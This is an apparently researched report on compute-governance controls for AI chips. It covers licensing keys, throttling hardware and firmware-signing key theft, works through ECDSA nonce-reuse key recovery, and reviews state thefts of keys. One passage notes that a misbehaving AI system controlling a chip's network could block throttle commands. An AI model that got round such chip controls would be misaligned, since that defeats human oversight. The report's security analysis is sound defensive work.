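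Another option is to guarantee that some functions always work. Petrie and colleagues call this a "baseline ruleset" and compare it to a bill of rights. A chip whose licence had expired would switch to a restricted mode instead of shutting down. It might still run in a cluster too small to train a dangerous model, with an external connection too slow for the cluster to be combined with others. It might also run AI models the authorities had approved in advance. Most chips that serve AI models to users could then work without a licence, and losing the licensing key would mainly interrupt the development of new models.

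It is hard to decide how much a baseline ruleset should allow. Petrie and Aarne note that a generous baseline would weaken the controls, while a very strict one would be almost the same as having none. The authorities also could not force owners to fix a security flaw in the baseline, because the guarantee only has value if nobody can revoke it. The authorities might also regret approving a model whose dangers became clear later. Petrie and Aarne expect a baseline ruleset to be technically very challenging in early versions of flexHEG, so the first chips with these controls would probably lack one.

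A regulator could also slow chips down without stopping them. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026) argues that a full shutdown disrupts harmless work and creates a single point of failure. It proposes four controls on a chip's memory system, such as shrinking its cache (a small, fast store of data) or delaying access to it. In simulations of an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, these controls cut the speed of AI calculations by up to 80%.

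The effect depended on what the chip was doing. A language model reads a prompt in one stage and writes its answer in another. Shrinking the cache to an eighth of its size slowed reading by 80% but writing by only 3%, whereas making the cache eight times slower to respond slowed writing much more than reading. Six programs unrelated to language models generally slowed down much less, although one slowed considerably when the controls restricted another type of memory.

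If a thief throttled a data centre by 80%, its chips would do a fifth of their normal work. That would be expensive but less disruptive than a shutdown, because running jobs could continue. The attack would be fast once a chip accepted the command. Even the slowest of the controls took full effect within about 80,000 clock cycles, or 57 microseconds at the A100's speed (the paper's figure of 50 milliseconds is an arithmetic error).

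Throttling would still require a key. Ma and colleagues suggest that a trusted authority outside the chip could trigger it, in which case the chip would have to verify cryptographically that the command was genuine. A key that signed such commands would be a disablement key, and a thief could steal it. The designers also keep the controls out of reach of software so that a misbehaving AI system cannot turn them off, so a lawful owner could not turn them off after an attack either.

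Throttle commands could instead expire after a few hours unless the authority renewed them. An owner under attack could then block further commands and wait for the chips to recover. A misbehaving user or AI system with control of the network connection could do the same.

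## Does the chipmaker's firmware-signing key already pose the same danger?

A chipmaker's firmware-signing key already poses largely the same danger. A thief who had it could make chips run without a licence, or stop them from running at all. Under Petrie's 2024 design, it would be more powerful than the licensing key. Smugglers have little reason to steal it today because their chips already run without permission, but licensing would give them a reason.

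### What a thief could sign

Suppose the group with 10,000 diverted H100s had stolen the firmware-signing key instead of the licensing key. It could alter the chips' firmware and sign the result. For example, it could:

- remove the licence check, so that the chip runs indefinitely
- replace the regulator's public key with its own, so that the chip accepts the group's licences and rejects the regulator's
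- add a function that stops the chip on a certain date or when it receives a command

The group would probably remove the check from its own chips. A thief who wanted to sell licences might replace the public key instead, because customers would then have to keep buying. A thief who wanted to shut down other people's chips would add the stop function but have to get the owners to install the firmware, perhaps by breaking into the chipmaker's update servers. The stop function would work even on chips without licensing, so that danger already exists.

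The thief might not need to copy the key. Petrie points out that an employee of the chipmaker could slip a backdoor into the firmware or produce a modified version of it.

Petrie suggests protecting licences by requiring several regulators to sign each one. This would not help against altered firmware, which would no longer check the regulators' signatures. If, for illustration, the yearly chance of theft were 0.1% for the licensing key and 1% for the firmware-signing key, and the two thefts were independent, the chance of losing at least one key in a year would be about 1.1%. Cutting the licensing key's risk to 0.01% would only lower this to about 1.01%.

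According to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Petrie's 2025 design mostly closes this second route by storing the regulator's public key in mask ROM, a type of permanent memory built into the circuit. Altered firmware could still stop the chip.

### How Nvidia's chips check their firmware

Petrie cites a product brief for one version of the H100 as evidence for the chip's secure boot, rollback protection and key revocation. A separate security device called the CEC provides all three, and it checks the contents of the GPU's firmware memory before the GPU is allowed to start.

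The GPU then makes checks of its own. Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes the sequence for Hopper, the generation that includes the H100, and for the newer Blackwell chips:

1. When the power comes on, a small security processor inside the GPU starts from read-only code that no update can change.
2. The driver, which is software on the host computer, tells this processor where to find the next piece of firmware. It also supplies a public key, a signature and a hash (a short digest of the firmware).
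3. The security processor checks the signature and, if it is valid, starts that firmware.
4. That firmware checks and starts the main firmware, which manages the GPU.

A respondent in *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, says that the CEC also checks the security processor's firmware and that the processor's read-only code then checks it again.

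"The firmware-signing key" may therefore be several keys. A thief would need the key that signs the stage containing the licence check, or one for an earlier stage that could be altered to skip the check. The thief might also have to get past encryption. Nvidia's *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPUs for Secure and Trustworthy AI* lists encrypted firmware among the protections the company added before the H100.

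If the thief had the right keys, secure boot would accept the altered firmware as genuine. Rollback protection would not stop the firmware, because the thief could give it a higher version number than the chip's counter. Revoking the key could work, but only on chips that receive the revocation, and smugglers would prevent their chips from receiving it.

Some settings can be changed without new firmware. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the security processor has an interface for changing options such as whether the chip uses its confidential-computing features, which shield a customer's data from the data centre's operator. A designer would have to keep the licence check out of this interface, or somebody might be able to switch the check off without any key.

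*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, August 2025 version) states that both generations run only firmware signed by Nvidia. It includes rollback attacks among the threats that confidential computing should resist, but excludes sophisticated physical attacks and denial-of-service attacks. It does not explain who at Nvidia can sign firmware, how many people must approve a signature or how the company stores its keys. Other documents give even less detail. The product brief for another version of the H100 lists secure boot only as "Supported" (NVIDIA, 2022).

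Corsec's *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* reports that the H100 was validated at Level 2 of FIPS 140-3, a US government security standard for cryptographic equipment. But validating the chip reveals little about how well Nvidia guards the keys it keeps at the company.

### The theft from Nvidia in 2022

Hackers have stolen signing keys from Nvidia before, though press reports describe keys for Windows software, not chip firmware. The group Lapsus$ broke into the company in February 2022 and claimed to have taken a terabyte of data. The group published about 20 gigabytes, according to HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware*. The files included two code-signing certificates that Nvidia had used to show that drivers and other programs came from the company.

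Criminals soon used Nvidia's two stolen code-signing certificates to sign malware. According to Tom's Hardware's *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware*, all the malware seen at the time used the certificate that had expired in 2014. Both certificates had expired, but Windows still accepted drivers signed with them because Microsoft had made an exception for certificates from before 29 July 2015, so that old devices would keep working. Revoking the stolen certificates risked blocking genuine Nvidia drivers too.

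Lapsus$ also threatened to leak more files unless Nvidia removed a limit on how fast its RTX 30 gaming cards could mine cryptocurrency. In the message quoted by Venafi, a security company, Lapsus$ told Nvidia to "push an update for all 30 series firmware". A group with the firmware-signing key could have made that update itself, so the demand suggests that Lapsus$ did not have the key.

### The MSI leak and Intel Boot Guard

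The computer maker MSI lost keys that do protect firmware. In April 2023, the ransomware group Money Message attacked the company and demanded $4 million. MSI did not pay, and the group began publishing what it had stolen, according to Help Net Security's *MSI's firmware, Intel Boot Guard private keys leaked*.

Some of the keys were for Intel Boot Guard, which makes a computer check its first piece of firmware before running it. The manufacturer burns a hash of its public key into fuses in the chipset. The computer uses that hash to check the public key, then follows a chain of signatures from the key to the firmware.

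In *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management*, Matrosov and Pagani (2025) counted four leaked Boot Guard keys affecting 116 MSI devices, 27 leaked keys for signing firmware images affecting 57 products, and a leaked Intel key used in 14 devices from several manufacturers. Both work at Binarly, a firmware security company. Binarly's *Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys* (2023) concluded that anyone with the Boot Guard keys could sign altered firmware that the affected devices would accept. The company also examined the firmware on MSI's website and found no sign that the attackers had planted malicious code there.

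MSI could not fix this by issuing a new key, because the fuses hold the hash of the old one. Matrosov and Pagani still found leaked Boot Guard keys in firmware released in 2025. Some of those keys had leaked in other incidents. In October 2022, somebody posted source code for Intel-based computers on GitHub, along with five Boot Guard keys. In 2025, Binarly found two more keys, unencrypted, in a firmware update package for Clevo devices.

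### The PKfail test keys

Most PCs and servers have a master key, called the "platform key", whose holder can change which other keys the computer trusts when it starts. This is much like being able to replace the regulator's public key in an AI chip. Some manufacturers have shipped devices with platform keys that were intended only for laboratory use.

Manufacturers are supposed to generate their own platform keys. But AMI, which supplies firmware code to many of them, included test keys for development, and some manufacturers left these in their finished products. CERT Coordination Center's *Insecure Platform Key (PK) used in UEFI system firmware signature* (2024) notes that the keys carried labels such as "DO NOT TRUST", but nothing in the software prevented manufacturers from leaving them in.

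In January 2023, the private half of a test key appeared on GitHub, where it stayed until June. It was encrypted with only a four-character password, according to Schneier on Security's *Compromising the Secure Boot Process* (2024). Binarly disclosed the problem in July 2024 under the name PKfail. Matrosov and Pagani traced the leaked key to 364 products from seven manufacturers, including Dell, Lenovo and Supermicro. Their collection of 80,000 firmware images covered more than a decade, and about 10% of the images used a test key of some kind.

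Binarly also let people upload firmware to be checked. *PKfail Two Months Later* (Pagani, 2024) reports test keys in medical devices, cash machines and voting machines. The CERT Coordination Center warns that an attacker with the private half of such a key could install software that survives a reinstallation of the operating system, or permanently shut the device down.

Manufacturers could fix PKfail with an update because the platform key is replaceable. By October 2025, Matrosov and Pagani had found almost no firmware from that year with the problem.

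The MSI and PKfail leaks show that even companies with a strong interest in protecting such keys can lose them, but they are imperfect evidence of the risk at Nvidia. PC makers combine firmware from several suppliers, so more companies handle the code and sometimes the keys, whereas Nvidia signs the firmware for its own GPUs. A leaked key for the server that houses an H100 would not let an attacker sign firmware for the H100 itself.

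### Mistakes with a genuine signature

A chipmaker can also defeat its own restriction by accident. Nvidia introduced its mining limit in early 2021 with the RTX 3060, a gaming card. That March, it mistakenly released a test driver that removed the limit on some of those cards. Nobody had stolen a key or forged a signature. Nvidia withdrew the driver but could not take back the copies people had already downloaded.

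A similar mistake in licensing firmware could permanently free diverted chips from licensing. Petrie notes that a chip will accept any signed release with a version number above its counter. If one release had a faulty licence check, the chipmaker could issue a corrected version and have owners raise their chips' counters, but smugglers would install the faulty version and never update again.

The companies responsible may not withdraw their approval of flawed software even when the flaw is known. Ars Technica's *Microsoft's Secure Boot has been broken for a decade* (2026) describes 11 defective "shims", small programs that help Linux start on computers with Secure Boot. At least one dated from 2013. Microsoft's signatures on the shims remained valid, so attackers could use these programs to bypass Secure Boot entirely.

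### Would a licensing key add much risk?

One argument for licensing is that its keys would add little danger, because the world already depends on chipmakers to protect more powerful ones. A hostile state that wanted to shut down a rival's data centres could try to steal Nvidia's firmware-signing key today. Under the 2024 design, the licensing key would not let that state do anything to the chips that it couldn't do with the firmware-signing key.

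The argument is right about what a thief could do, but it leaves out how licensing would change the chance of a theft. A regulator would hold a new key, with its own staff, backups and servers for an attacker to target. The regulator would also use its key more often than a chipmaker, which needs to sign firmware only for new releases and can lock its key away in between. Under the 2025 design, the licensing key might be in use around the clock.

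Licensing would also make the existing firmware-signing key a more attractive target. The key is now mainly useful for spying on or sabotaging data centres. If chips needed licences, it would also be valuable to anyone with diverted chips, and to criminals who could sell to them. The Lapsus$ demand shows that a restriction can attract hackers even when it only slows cryptocurrency mining on gaming cards, and licensing would restrict far more expensive chips.

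Pointing to the existing danger is therefore a good reply to people who mainly fear sabotage by a hostile state, since such a state already has a motive to steal the firmware-signing key. It is a weaker reply to people who worry about criminals and smugglers, whose motive would be largely new. However, a smuggler who stole either key would mostly undo the protection that licensing added.

A government that adopted the 2024 design would have to ensure that the chipmaker guarded its firmware-signing key at least as well as the regulator guarded the licensing key. It could not assume the chipmaker would do this unprompted. Petrie warns that chipmakers may put low costs and their customers' convenience first, and recommends that independent auditors and security researchers test the design. The government could also have chips accept new firmware only if both the chipmaker and the regulator had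 signed it. A thief would then need both keys, but waiting for the regulator's signature could delay urgent security fixes.

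## Could licences be forged without stealing a key?

An attacker could forge licences without stealing a key, by calculating the private key from public information. A weakness in the signature algorithm would let someone calculate the private key from the public key. A fault in the regulator's signing software could also leak the private key through the licences it signs.

An attacker who broke the algorithm would end up with the same key as a thief and could do the same things with it. Guarded rooms and tamper-resistant devices would not prevent this, because the attacker would never go near them. Dividing the key among several regulators would not help either. The regulator might never find out, since nobody would have broken in.

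### Sony's mistake with the PlayStation 3

Sony designed its PlayStation 3 games console to run only software that Sony had signed. In December 2010, the hacker group fail0verflow showed at the Chaos Communication Congress in Berlin that it could calculate Sony's private keys from the company's published signatures. Sony's signatures used the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA), which Petrie also chose for the main security blocks in the 2025 design.

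ECDSA needs a new secret random number, *k*, for every signature, but Sony used the same *k* every time. Cryptographers also call *k* a nonce, but it is different from the nonce in a licence, which comes from the chip and is not secret.

The arithmetic wraps around at a large public number, much as hours wrap around at 12. The signer turns the message into a number *z* and uses *k* to calculate another number, *r*. Anyone who knows *k* can calculate *r*, but nobody has published a practical way to get from *r* back to *k*. With the private key *d*, the signer then calculates:

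*s* = (*z* + *r* × *d*) / *k*

The signature consists of *r* and *s*. An outsider knows *z*, *r* and *s*, which leaves one equation with two unknowns, *d* and *k*.

If the signer uses the same *k* for two messages, *r* is also the same, and the outsider has two equations:

*s*<sub>1</sub> = (*z*<sub>1</sub> + *r* × *d*) / *k*

*s*<sub>2</sub> = (*z*<sub>2</sub> + *r* × *d*) / *k*

Subtracting one from the other removes the term that contains the private key. The outsider can then find *k*, and put it back into the first equation to find *d*:

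*k* = (*z*<sub>1</sub> − *z*<sub>2</sub>) / (*s*<sub>1</sub> − *s*<sub>2</sub>)

*d* = (*s*<sub>1</sub> × *k* − *z*<sub>1</sub>) / *r*

For example, suppose the arithmetic wraps around at 101 and both signatures have *r* = 30. The first message has *z* = 25 and *s* = 37, and the second has *z* = 60 and *s* = 97. Then *k* is 35/60, which equals 9 in this arithmetic because 9 × 60 is 540, or 35 more than a multiple of 101. The private key is (37 × 9 − 25)/30, which equals 17. The common 256-bit keys have up to 78 digits, but an ordinary computer can do the same calculation instantly.

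A regulator that made Sony's mistake would expose its licensing key when it issued its second licence. A less obvious fault could take longer to expose the key. If a faulty random number generator could produce only 2<sup>64</sup> different values of *k*, a regulator signing the 2025 design's two billion licences a day would have an even chance of repeating a value within about two and a half days. Someone who saw only the licences for 10,000 chips, 1% of the total, would need about eight months for the same chance of seeing a repeat. Even without a repeat, an attacker can sometimes recover the key if parts of *k* are predictable.

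Software can avoid the problem by calculating *k* from the private key and the message, so that different messages get different values. The regulator could make this change without changing the chips, because only the signer uses *k*. But if it had already issued two licences with the same *k*, the key would stay exposed. Regulators should also expect attackers to use AI to look for such faults. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model found implementation errors in several major cryptographic libraries.

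### The state of cryptography in December 2026

RSA, another widely used algorithm, relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers that multiply to give a large public number. In 2020, researchers factored an 829-bit challenge number, which would have taken a single processor core about 2,700 years. By late 2026, the public record had risen to 896 bits.

Cryptographers already consider 1,024-bit keys too short, but 2,048-bit keys, a common size today, are much harder to break. By the usual formula for the best published factoring method, compared with an 896-bit number, a 1,024-bit number is about 30 times harder to factor and a 2,048-bit number is tens of billions of times harder.

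A new mathematical idea can weaken an algorithm much more suddenly. HAWK was a signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers, which could break RSA and ECDSA if engineers built a large enough one. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was considering it as a standard, and it had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found an unexploited symmetry in HAWK's mathematics that halved its effective key size. For the smallest version, the expected number of operations needed to recover a key fell from 2<sup>64</sup> to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of 67 million.

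The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The researcher who supervised the model was not an expert in this branch of cryptography. According to Birch's *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (2026), HAWK's designers confirmed the finding and withdrew the scheme. Larger HAWK keys remained impractical to attack, and no deployed system used HAWK. But the cryptographer Matthew Green notes in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that anyone can check the attack on the weaker version by running code that recovers keys and signs chosen messages. If a chip trusted such a key, an attacker could use the recovered key to sign a forged licence.

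On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so even correctly written software would have them. The companies say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, years earlier than previously planned.

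The joint statement does not name the affected algorithms, and the companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, confirmed on 6 December that the companies would not publish the methods. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported that a statement from the NSA and two other US agencies refers only to discoveries that "impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". NIST's statement names no algorithms either, and Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, understands that the experts who know the details are sworn to secrecy.

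It is therefore unclear whether ECDSA is affected. The Financial Times reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, according to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026). The public evidence does not support the conclusion that the problem lies instead with elliptic curves, the other main family in use. The findings might concern an older algorithm, or make an attack easier without making it practical. Still, a designer choosing an algorithm for a new chip would have good reason not to rely on ECDSA alone.

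### When the algorithm is part of the chip

Someone who broke ECDSA could forge licences for every security block on every chip that uses Petrie's 2025 design. A software update could switch most computers to a different algorithm, but not these blocks, because both the ECDSA circuit and the regulator's public key are part of the silicon. Separate keys for different batches would only make the attacker repeat the calculation for each batch.

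The NSA has warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*). New purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. An executive order also moved the deadline for completing the federal transition from 2035 to 2030 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

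An AI chip designed now could still be in use after that deadline. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add new security hardware to all leading designs. They also cite an Epoch AI estimate that a generation of chips stops being useful for frontier AI development 2.7 to 3.9 years after the next one launches. If work began in December 2026, the new chips would therefore finish displacing older ones between mid-2030 and late 2034. Their signature algorithm would have to stay secure for longer, until the new chips went out of use.

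Signature algorithms can normally be replaced less urgently than encryption, because a spy can record encrypted messages today and read them after a future breakthrough, but a licence forged after the chips have been scrapped is worthless. This is little help to designers of hardwired chips, who have to choose the algorithm years before the last chip retires.

The 2024 firmware design is more flexible, since the chipmaker could release firmware that checks licences with a new algorithm. But an attacker who could also break the algorithm that protects firmware could sign an altered version. FlexHEG's rules can change when enough of the designated parties approve an update, but it has the same weak point. The algorithm that protects updates therefore needs to be at least as strong as the one that protects licences.

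### Post-quantum signatures

The most direct remedy is to replace ECDSA with a post-quantum signature. NIST's main choice is ML-DSA, which uses lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Another option is SLH-DSA, which uses only hash functions. The table compares small versions of each with the older algorithms.

| Algorithm | Based on | Signature size | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
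| ECDSA (256-bit) | Elliptic curves | 64 bytes | A large quantum computer would break it; unclear whether the withheld findings affect it |
| RSA-2048 | Factoring | 256 bytes | A large quantum computer would break it; reportedly not broken by the withheld findings |
| ML-DSA-44 | Structured lattices | 2,420 bytes | No practical attack known, but new research raises long-term questions |
| SLH-DSA-128s | Hash functions | 7,856 bytes | The new lattice research does not apply to it |

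The questions about ML-DSA come from papers that Anthropic published on 30 November 2026, which are unrelated to the findings in the joint statement. The papers describe a quantum algorithm that exploits the structure of the lattices behind ML-DSA. The attack becomes much better than earlier ones only as the lattice's degree, a measure of its size, grows very large, and ML-DSA keeps the degree at 256. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a review by a group of cryptographers, found that even 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest version of ML-DSA.

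CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon, but it is not known whether any improvement will threaten the real standards. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, recommends that people already using ML-DSA do nothing for now and prepare to change the key size or algorithm later. That is sensible for software, but the owner of a hardwired chip could not make such a change. CIRG's advice to choose the highest security level an application can support suits these chips better.

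Chip space is another constraint. Petrie's ECDSA block needs about 40,000 transistors. Storing one ML-DSA-44 signature in ordinary on-chip memory, at six transistors per bit, would take about 116,000. Across 10,000 blocks, that storage alone would use around 1.5% of an H100's transistors, and the circuits that check the signature would add more. Blocks could save space by processing the signature in pieces.

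SLH-DSA signatures are simpler to check but slow to produce, which would be a burden at 23,000 licences a second. If one signature could cover all the nonces from a chip with 1,000 blocks, the rate would fall to about 23 signatures a second.

Changing the algorithm would not make careless signing safe. ML-DSA also masks the private key with a new secret value for each signature, and reusing that value for different messages can expose the key.

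### Requiring two signatures

A chip could require two valid signatures on every licence, made with different algorithms, so that an attacker would have to break both. CIRG encourages such combinations, provided the algorithms have different mathematical foundations. ECDSA with SLH-DSA would meet that condition, whereas a single discovery might break two schemes based on similar lattices.

A chip that accepted either signature would be much less secure than one that required both, because an attacker would only have to forge the easier one. Suppose each algorithm has a 5% chance of being broken during the chips' working life, and the two chances are independent. Requiring both signatures reduces the chance of forgery to 0.25%. Accepting either raises it to 9.75%, which is worse than using one algorithm alone.

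Designers might still want chips to accept either signature in case a key is lost. If each key had a 1% chance of being destroyed, a chip that needed both would have about a 2% chance of losing its licences, compared with 0.01% for a chip that accepted either. The risk matters most in the 2025 design, where a lost key cannot be replaced. Good backups would be a safer way to protect against it. The regulator should also keep the two signing systems separate, since a faulty random number generator shared by both could expose both keys.

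### Using different algorithms in different blocks

Petrie's remedy is to build security blocks that use different algorithms into the same chip. Someone who broke ECDSA could forge licences for the ECDSA blocks, but the others would stay locked. How much this helps depends on how many blocks use each algorithm and what those blocks control.

Suppose a chip has 1,000 blocks and an attacker needs more than half of them working. If 600 use ECDSA, breaking ECDSA is enough. If only 400 do, the attacker must still defeat at least 101 others on each chip, or about a million across 10,000 chips. That is about a fifth of the work needed when no algorithm is broken. It would be better to put blocks using each algorithm on every essential path through the chip, so that all useful work depends on every algorithm. Breaking one algorithm would then leave the whole chip locked, just as it would if every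 licence needed two signatures.

A broken algorithm would not affect Petrie's blocks that rely on a shared list of secret bits. Each block shares 10,000 bits with the regulator, and each licence must contain 50 that the block selects at random. After five years, past licences might have revealed half the bits. Petrie estimates that an attacker would then need about 2<sup>25</sup> guesses, or roughly a year at one per second. But if the block selected new bits after each failed attempt, some selections would contain mostly bits the attacker already knew, and the average number of guesses needed would fall to about 1.8 million, or three weeks at the same rate. Sharing more secret bits would fix this, but each block would need more memory and the regulator would have to guard a larger database of secrets.

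## Why would intelligence services want these keys?

An intelligence service might want a governance key to run AI chips its country is not supposed to have, to prepare to shut down a rival's chips in a crisis, to learn who holds licences, or to discredit the system by revealing a theft. There is no public evidence that a state has stolen a governance key for AI chips, so these aims are inferences from what the keys would do. But there is good evidence that states have stolen comparable secrets from the telephone and security industries, and that somebody used stolen signing keys to sabotage Iran's nuclear programme.

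### Four aims

A state that wanted to run restricted chips would need the licensing key, or the firmware-signing key if the chips used the 2024 design. It might have to be more careful than a smuggler if it had signed an agreement to limit its AI development. Aarne and Petrie describe how a government could let some of its chips "go missing", move them to a secret data centre and deny knowing about it. One remedy they suggest is refusing to license the missing chips. A government with a stolen licensing key could publicly agree to this and then license the chips itself. The forged licences would never leave its data centre, so no outsider would see them.

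With a key, the state would also not need to tamper with its chips one by one, and using the key would leave no marks for an inspector to find. Ansari worries less about states altering individual chips than about a backdoor inserted into a whole production run.

To shut down a rival's chips, a state would want the disablement key, the firmware-signing key or a way to destroy every copy of the licensing key. In each case, it would have to keep its plan secret until the attack, when the victim would see its chips stop.

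A service that only wanted to learn who was licensed could read the regulator's records without needing a private key. The records would list device IDs and owners, and the renewal dates would show which chips were in use. At Petrie's example rate of two licences per block per day, a spy could tell to within about half a day when a secret training project had started or stopped. The spy would want to stay hidden to keep reading the records, which would later supply the device IDs needed for stop commands.

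A state that wanted to discredit licensing could use any governance key, but it would have to reveal the theft. It could prove that it had the key by signing a statement no regulator would sign, and anyone with the public key could check the signature. It could also publish the licensing key, which would let anyone with diverted chips make their own licences. Either step would warn the regulator and probably end the state's other uses of the key. Discrediting licensing therefore suits a government that opposes the whole system or expects to lose the key soon anyway.

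### The SIM-card keys

A SIM card holds a secret key, and the mobile network holds a copy. The phone uses the key to prove which customer it belongs to and to set up encryption for calls. The Intercept (2015) published documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), about a joint effort by the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, to collect these keys in bulk.

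The companies that prepare SIM cards send each network a file containing the keys for every new batch, and the agencies tried to intercept those files. GCHQ searched the emails of staff at SIM suppliers and mobile networks for technical terms, scored more than 150 addresses by how often the terms appeared, and focused on those with the highest scores. In one two-week trial it accessed the emails of 130 people and obtained nearly 8,000 keys. In another it obtained 85,000 keys from six addresses. Many suppliers protected the files with weak encryption, and some occasionally used none.

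GCHQ also claimed to have planted malware on computers at Gemalto, the world's largest maker of SIM cards. Six days after the story appeared, Gemalto (2015) said that an operation by the two agencies had "probably happened" but had reached only its office networks, which held no SIM keys. It also said it had never sold cards to the Somali network from which GCHQ reportedly took 300,000 keys. By Gemalto's reading of the documents, only 38 of the 1,719 key exchanges came from SIM suppliers.

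Gemalto had a strong commercial reason to reassure its customers, and six days is a short time to investigate intrusions that were more than three years old. Its account is therefore weak evidence that its most secure networks were untouched. But the dispute is mostly about where the keys leaked. The documents describe an automated system for collecting keys, which is strong evidence that the agencies wanted them.

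SIM keys suit secret use particularly well. A service that has them can record encrypted calls over the air and decrypt them without contacting the network, so it leaves no trace there. It can also decrypt calls it recorded before it had the keys. A licensing key would give a state no access to past information, but the state could use it just as secretly on its own chips.

The closest parallel in AI chip designs is a security block that shares a secret with the regulator. Someone would have to create those secrets, put them in the chips and send copies to the regulator. GCHQ's method was designed to intercept such deliveries. Petrie's main blocks avoid this problem because the factory needs only the regulator's public key. Careful delivery also helps. GCHQ's automated system obtained nothing from Pakistani networks, which were priority targets, and the agency thought the networks might have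 adopted more secure transfers.

### The RSA breach

RSA, an American security company, made SecurID tokens, small fobs showing a six-digit login code that typically changes every 60 seconds. Each token calculates its codes from a secret number called a seed, and the customer's server calculates the same codes from a copy of the seed. Anyone who steals the seed can calculate them too.

More than 40 million tokens were in use in early 2011, according to WIRED's *The Full Story of the Stunning RSA Hack Can Finally Be Told*. RSA kept the seeds on a single server, partly as a backup for customers who lost their own copies. The hackers reached it in several steps:

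1. An employee in Australia opened a spreadsheet attached to an email titled "2011 Recruitment plan". It used an unknown flaw in Adobe Flash to install malware.
2. The hackers took usernames and passwords from the computer's memory, used them to log in to other machines, and repeated the process until they had administrators' accounts.
3. They found the one internet-connected server that could contact the seed server. It normally fetched a few seeds every 15 minutes for new customers.
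4. They sent thousands of requests a second through that connection, and spent nine hours copying out the seeds.

An RSA analyst traced the stolen file to a rented server and tried to delete it, but the hackers had moved it seconds earlier.

RSA disclosed the breach on 17 March 2011. On 2 June, it confirmed that hackers had used the stolen information in an attempted attack on the defence contractor Lockheed Martin, according to ITPro's *RSA offers token replacement after Lockheed attacks* (2011). Keith Alexander, then head of US Cyber Command, went further in his *Statement of General Keith B. Alexander* (2012) to the Senate, saying that intruders with counterfeit credentials had victimised at least one American defence contractor, which he did not name. Breaking Defense (2012) reported that he attributed the theft to China at the same hearing. WIRED says the hackers worked for the Chinese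 military.

The attackers seem to have stolen from RSA mainly to reach its customers. A state could likewise target a regulator or chipmaker solely for its governance keys.

The attack on Lockheed Martin came about two months after RSA's public warning, so stolen secrets can stay useful long after the victim learns of the theft. Lockheed was still replacing 45,000 tokens in June, according to Dark Reading's *RSA Offers SecurID Token Replacement For Customers In Wake Of Lockheed Hack*. The Defense Department replaced all of its tokens, and Alexander reported no related intrusions into its networks.

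To log in, the hackers needed a username, a password or PIN, and a way to tell whose token a seed belonged to, as well as the seed itself. RSA's staff unplugged much of the company's network to try to protect the records that matched seeds to customers. A regulator could protect its own records in advance by storing its list of device IDs separately from its keys.

### Stuxnet and Volt Typhoon

The SIM keys and SecurID seeds were shared secrets, whereas Stuxnet involved private signing keys, which makes it a closer parallel to the theft of a governance key. The computer worm, discovered in June 2010, sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has officially acknowledged responsibility.

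Stuxnet installed drivers that carried valid signatures from Realtek, a Taiwanese chip company, so Windows treated them as genuine. After Realtek's certificate was revoked in July 2010, researchers found a similar driver signed in the name of JMicron, another Taiwanese firm. Nobody has publicly established how the thieves got the keys. The signatures helped the worm avoid suspicion, but its makers relied on infected USB sticks and flaws in Windows to get it into the target plant.

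A state with a stolen disablement key would also need a route to the chips, and might have to prepare it years in advance. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group, appears to have done this with other infrastructure. In February 2024, American agencies and several allies warned that the group had broken into communications, energy, transport and water systems in the United States, and had kept access to some networks for at least five years. The agencies judged that it was preparing to disrupt these systems in a crisis or war, because its targets and behaviour did not fit ordinary spying. China denies the allegation. The group's long-term access is well documented, but its purpose is inferred, since it had not carried out such an attack.

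A stolen key is easier to keep than a route into a network. The thief can store a copy of the key offline, where the victim cannot find it, but any security review might reveal the route. Suppose the victim has a 10% chance each year of replacing the key and a 20% chance of discovering the route. If the two are independent, the chance that the thief still has both after five years is (0.9 × 0.8)<sup>5</sup>, or about 19%. A state that wanted a dependable weapon would have to keep stealing new keys and opening new routes.

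The table compares the four aims with the closest real cases.

| Aim | What the state would need | Secret or open? | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run restricted chips | Licensing key, or firmware-signing key in the 2024 design | Secret throughout | Quiet use of stolen SIM keys; no known case involving AI chips |
| Disable a rival's chips | Disablement key or firmware-signing key, and a route to the chips | Secret until the attack | Signing keys used by Stuxnet; access kept by Volt Typhoon |
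| Learn who is licensed | The regulator's records, but no private key | Secret throughout | GCHQ's search for customer information at mobile networks |
| Discredit the system | Any governance key | Open | None among these cases; inference only |

### Incentives in a crisis

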